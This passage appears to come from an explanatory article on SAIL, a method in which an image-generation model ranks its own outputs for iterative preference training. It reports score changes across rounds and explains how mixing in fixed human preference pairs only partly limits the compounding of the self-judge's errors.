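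Other results also show signs of saturation. SDXL's PickScore fell from 22.53 to 22.51 in its second round, while its other scores rose. On PartiPrompts, a set of 1,632 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward fell from 0.320 to 0.307 in the last round, although its HPSv2 and aesthetic scores still rose.

He and colleagues also tried choosing the pairs in round 1 with an aesthetic predictor. This raised the aesthetic score to 5.53 but left HPSv2 at 26.35, slightly below its value at the start of the round, so the predictor was a narrower guide than the model's own judgments. Choosing two of the eight images at random and having the model rank them achieved 81% of the round's gain in ImageReward but only 18% of its gain in HPSv2. They did not train on the best images alone, so their results don't show how much the worst ones contribute.

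### Keeping the self-judge's errors in check

A model that judges its own images can reinforce its own mistakes. If the first training stage makes saturated images slightly more likely, the model scores them higher, so they win more pairs and become more likely still. SAIL therefore keeps the original human pairs in every round, one for every four generated pairs. The human pairs don't change as the model does, so they keep pulling it back towards what people chose.

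Without them, He and colleagues report, images from different seeds became similar, the model grew overconfident in its rankings, and it judged images less accurately. In round 2, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86, while ImageReward still rose to 0.156 (0.173 with mixing) and HPSv2 rose to 26.55 (26.65 with mixing). These changes are milder than the "significant drop" the paper describes, but one round is a short test because the errors are supposed to compound.

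At this ratio, the human pairs reduce the self-judge's errors but don't fully correct them. Suppose the self-judge picks the more saturated image in 60% of pairs and people pick it in 40%. With four generated pairs for each human one, the more saturated image is preferred in 56% of all pairs, so training still favours it. Half the pairs would have to be human to remove the bias. The human pairs also cannot correct a flaw that appears only in the model's newer images, because they contain no examples of it.
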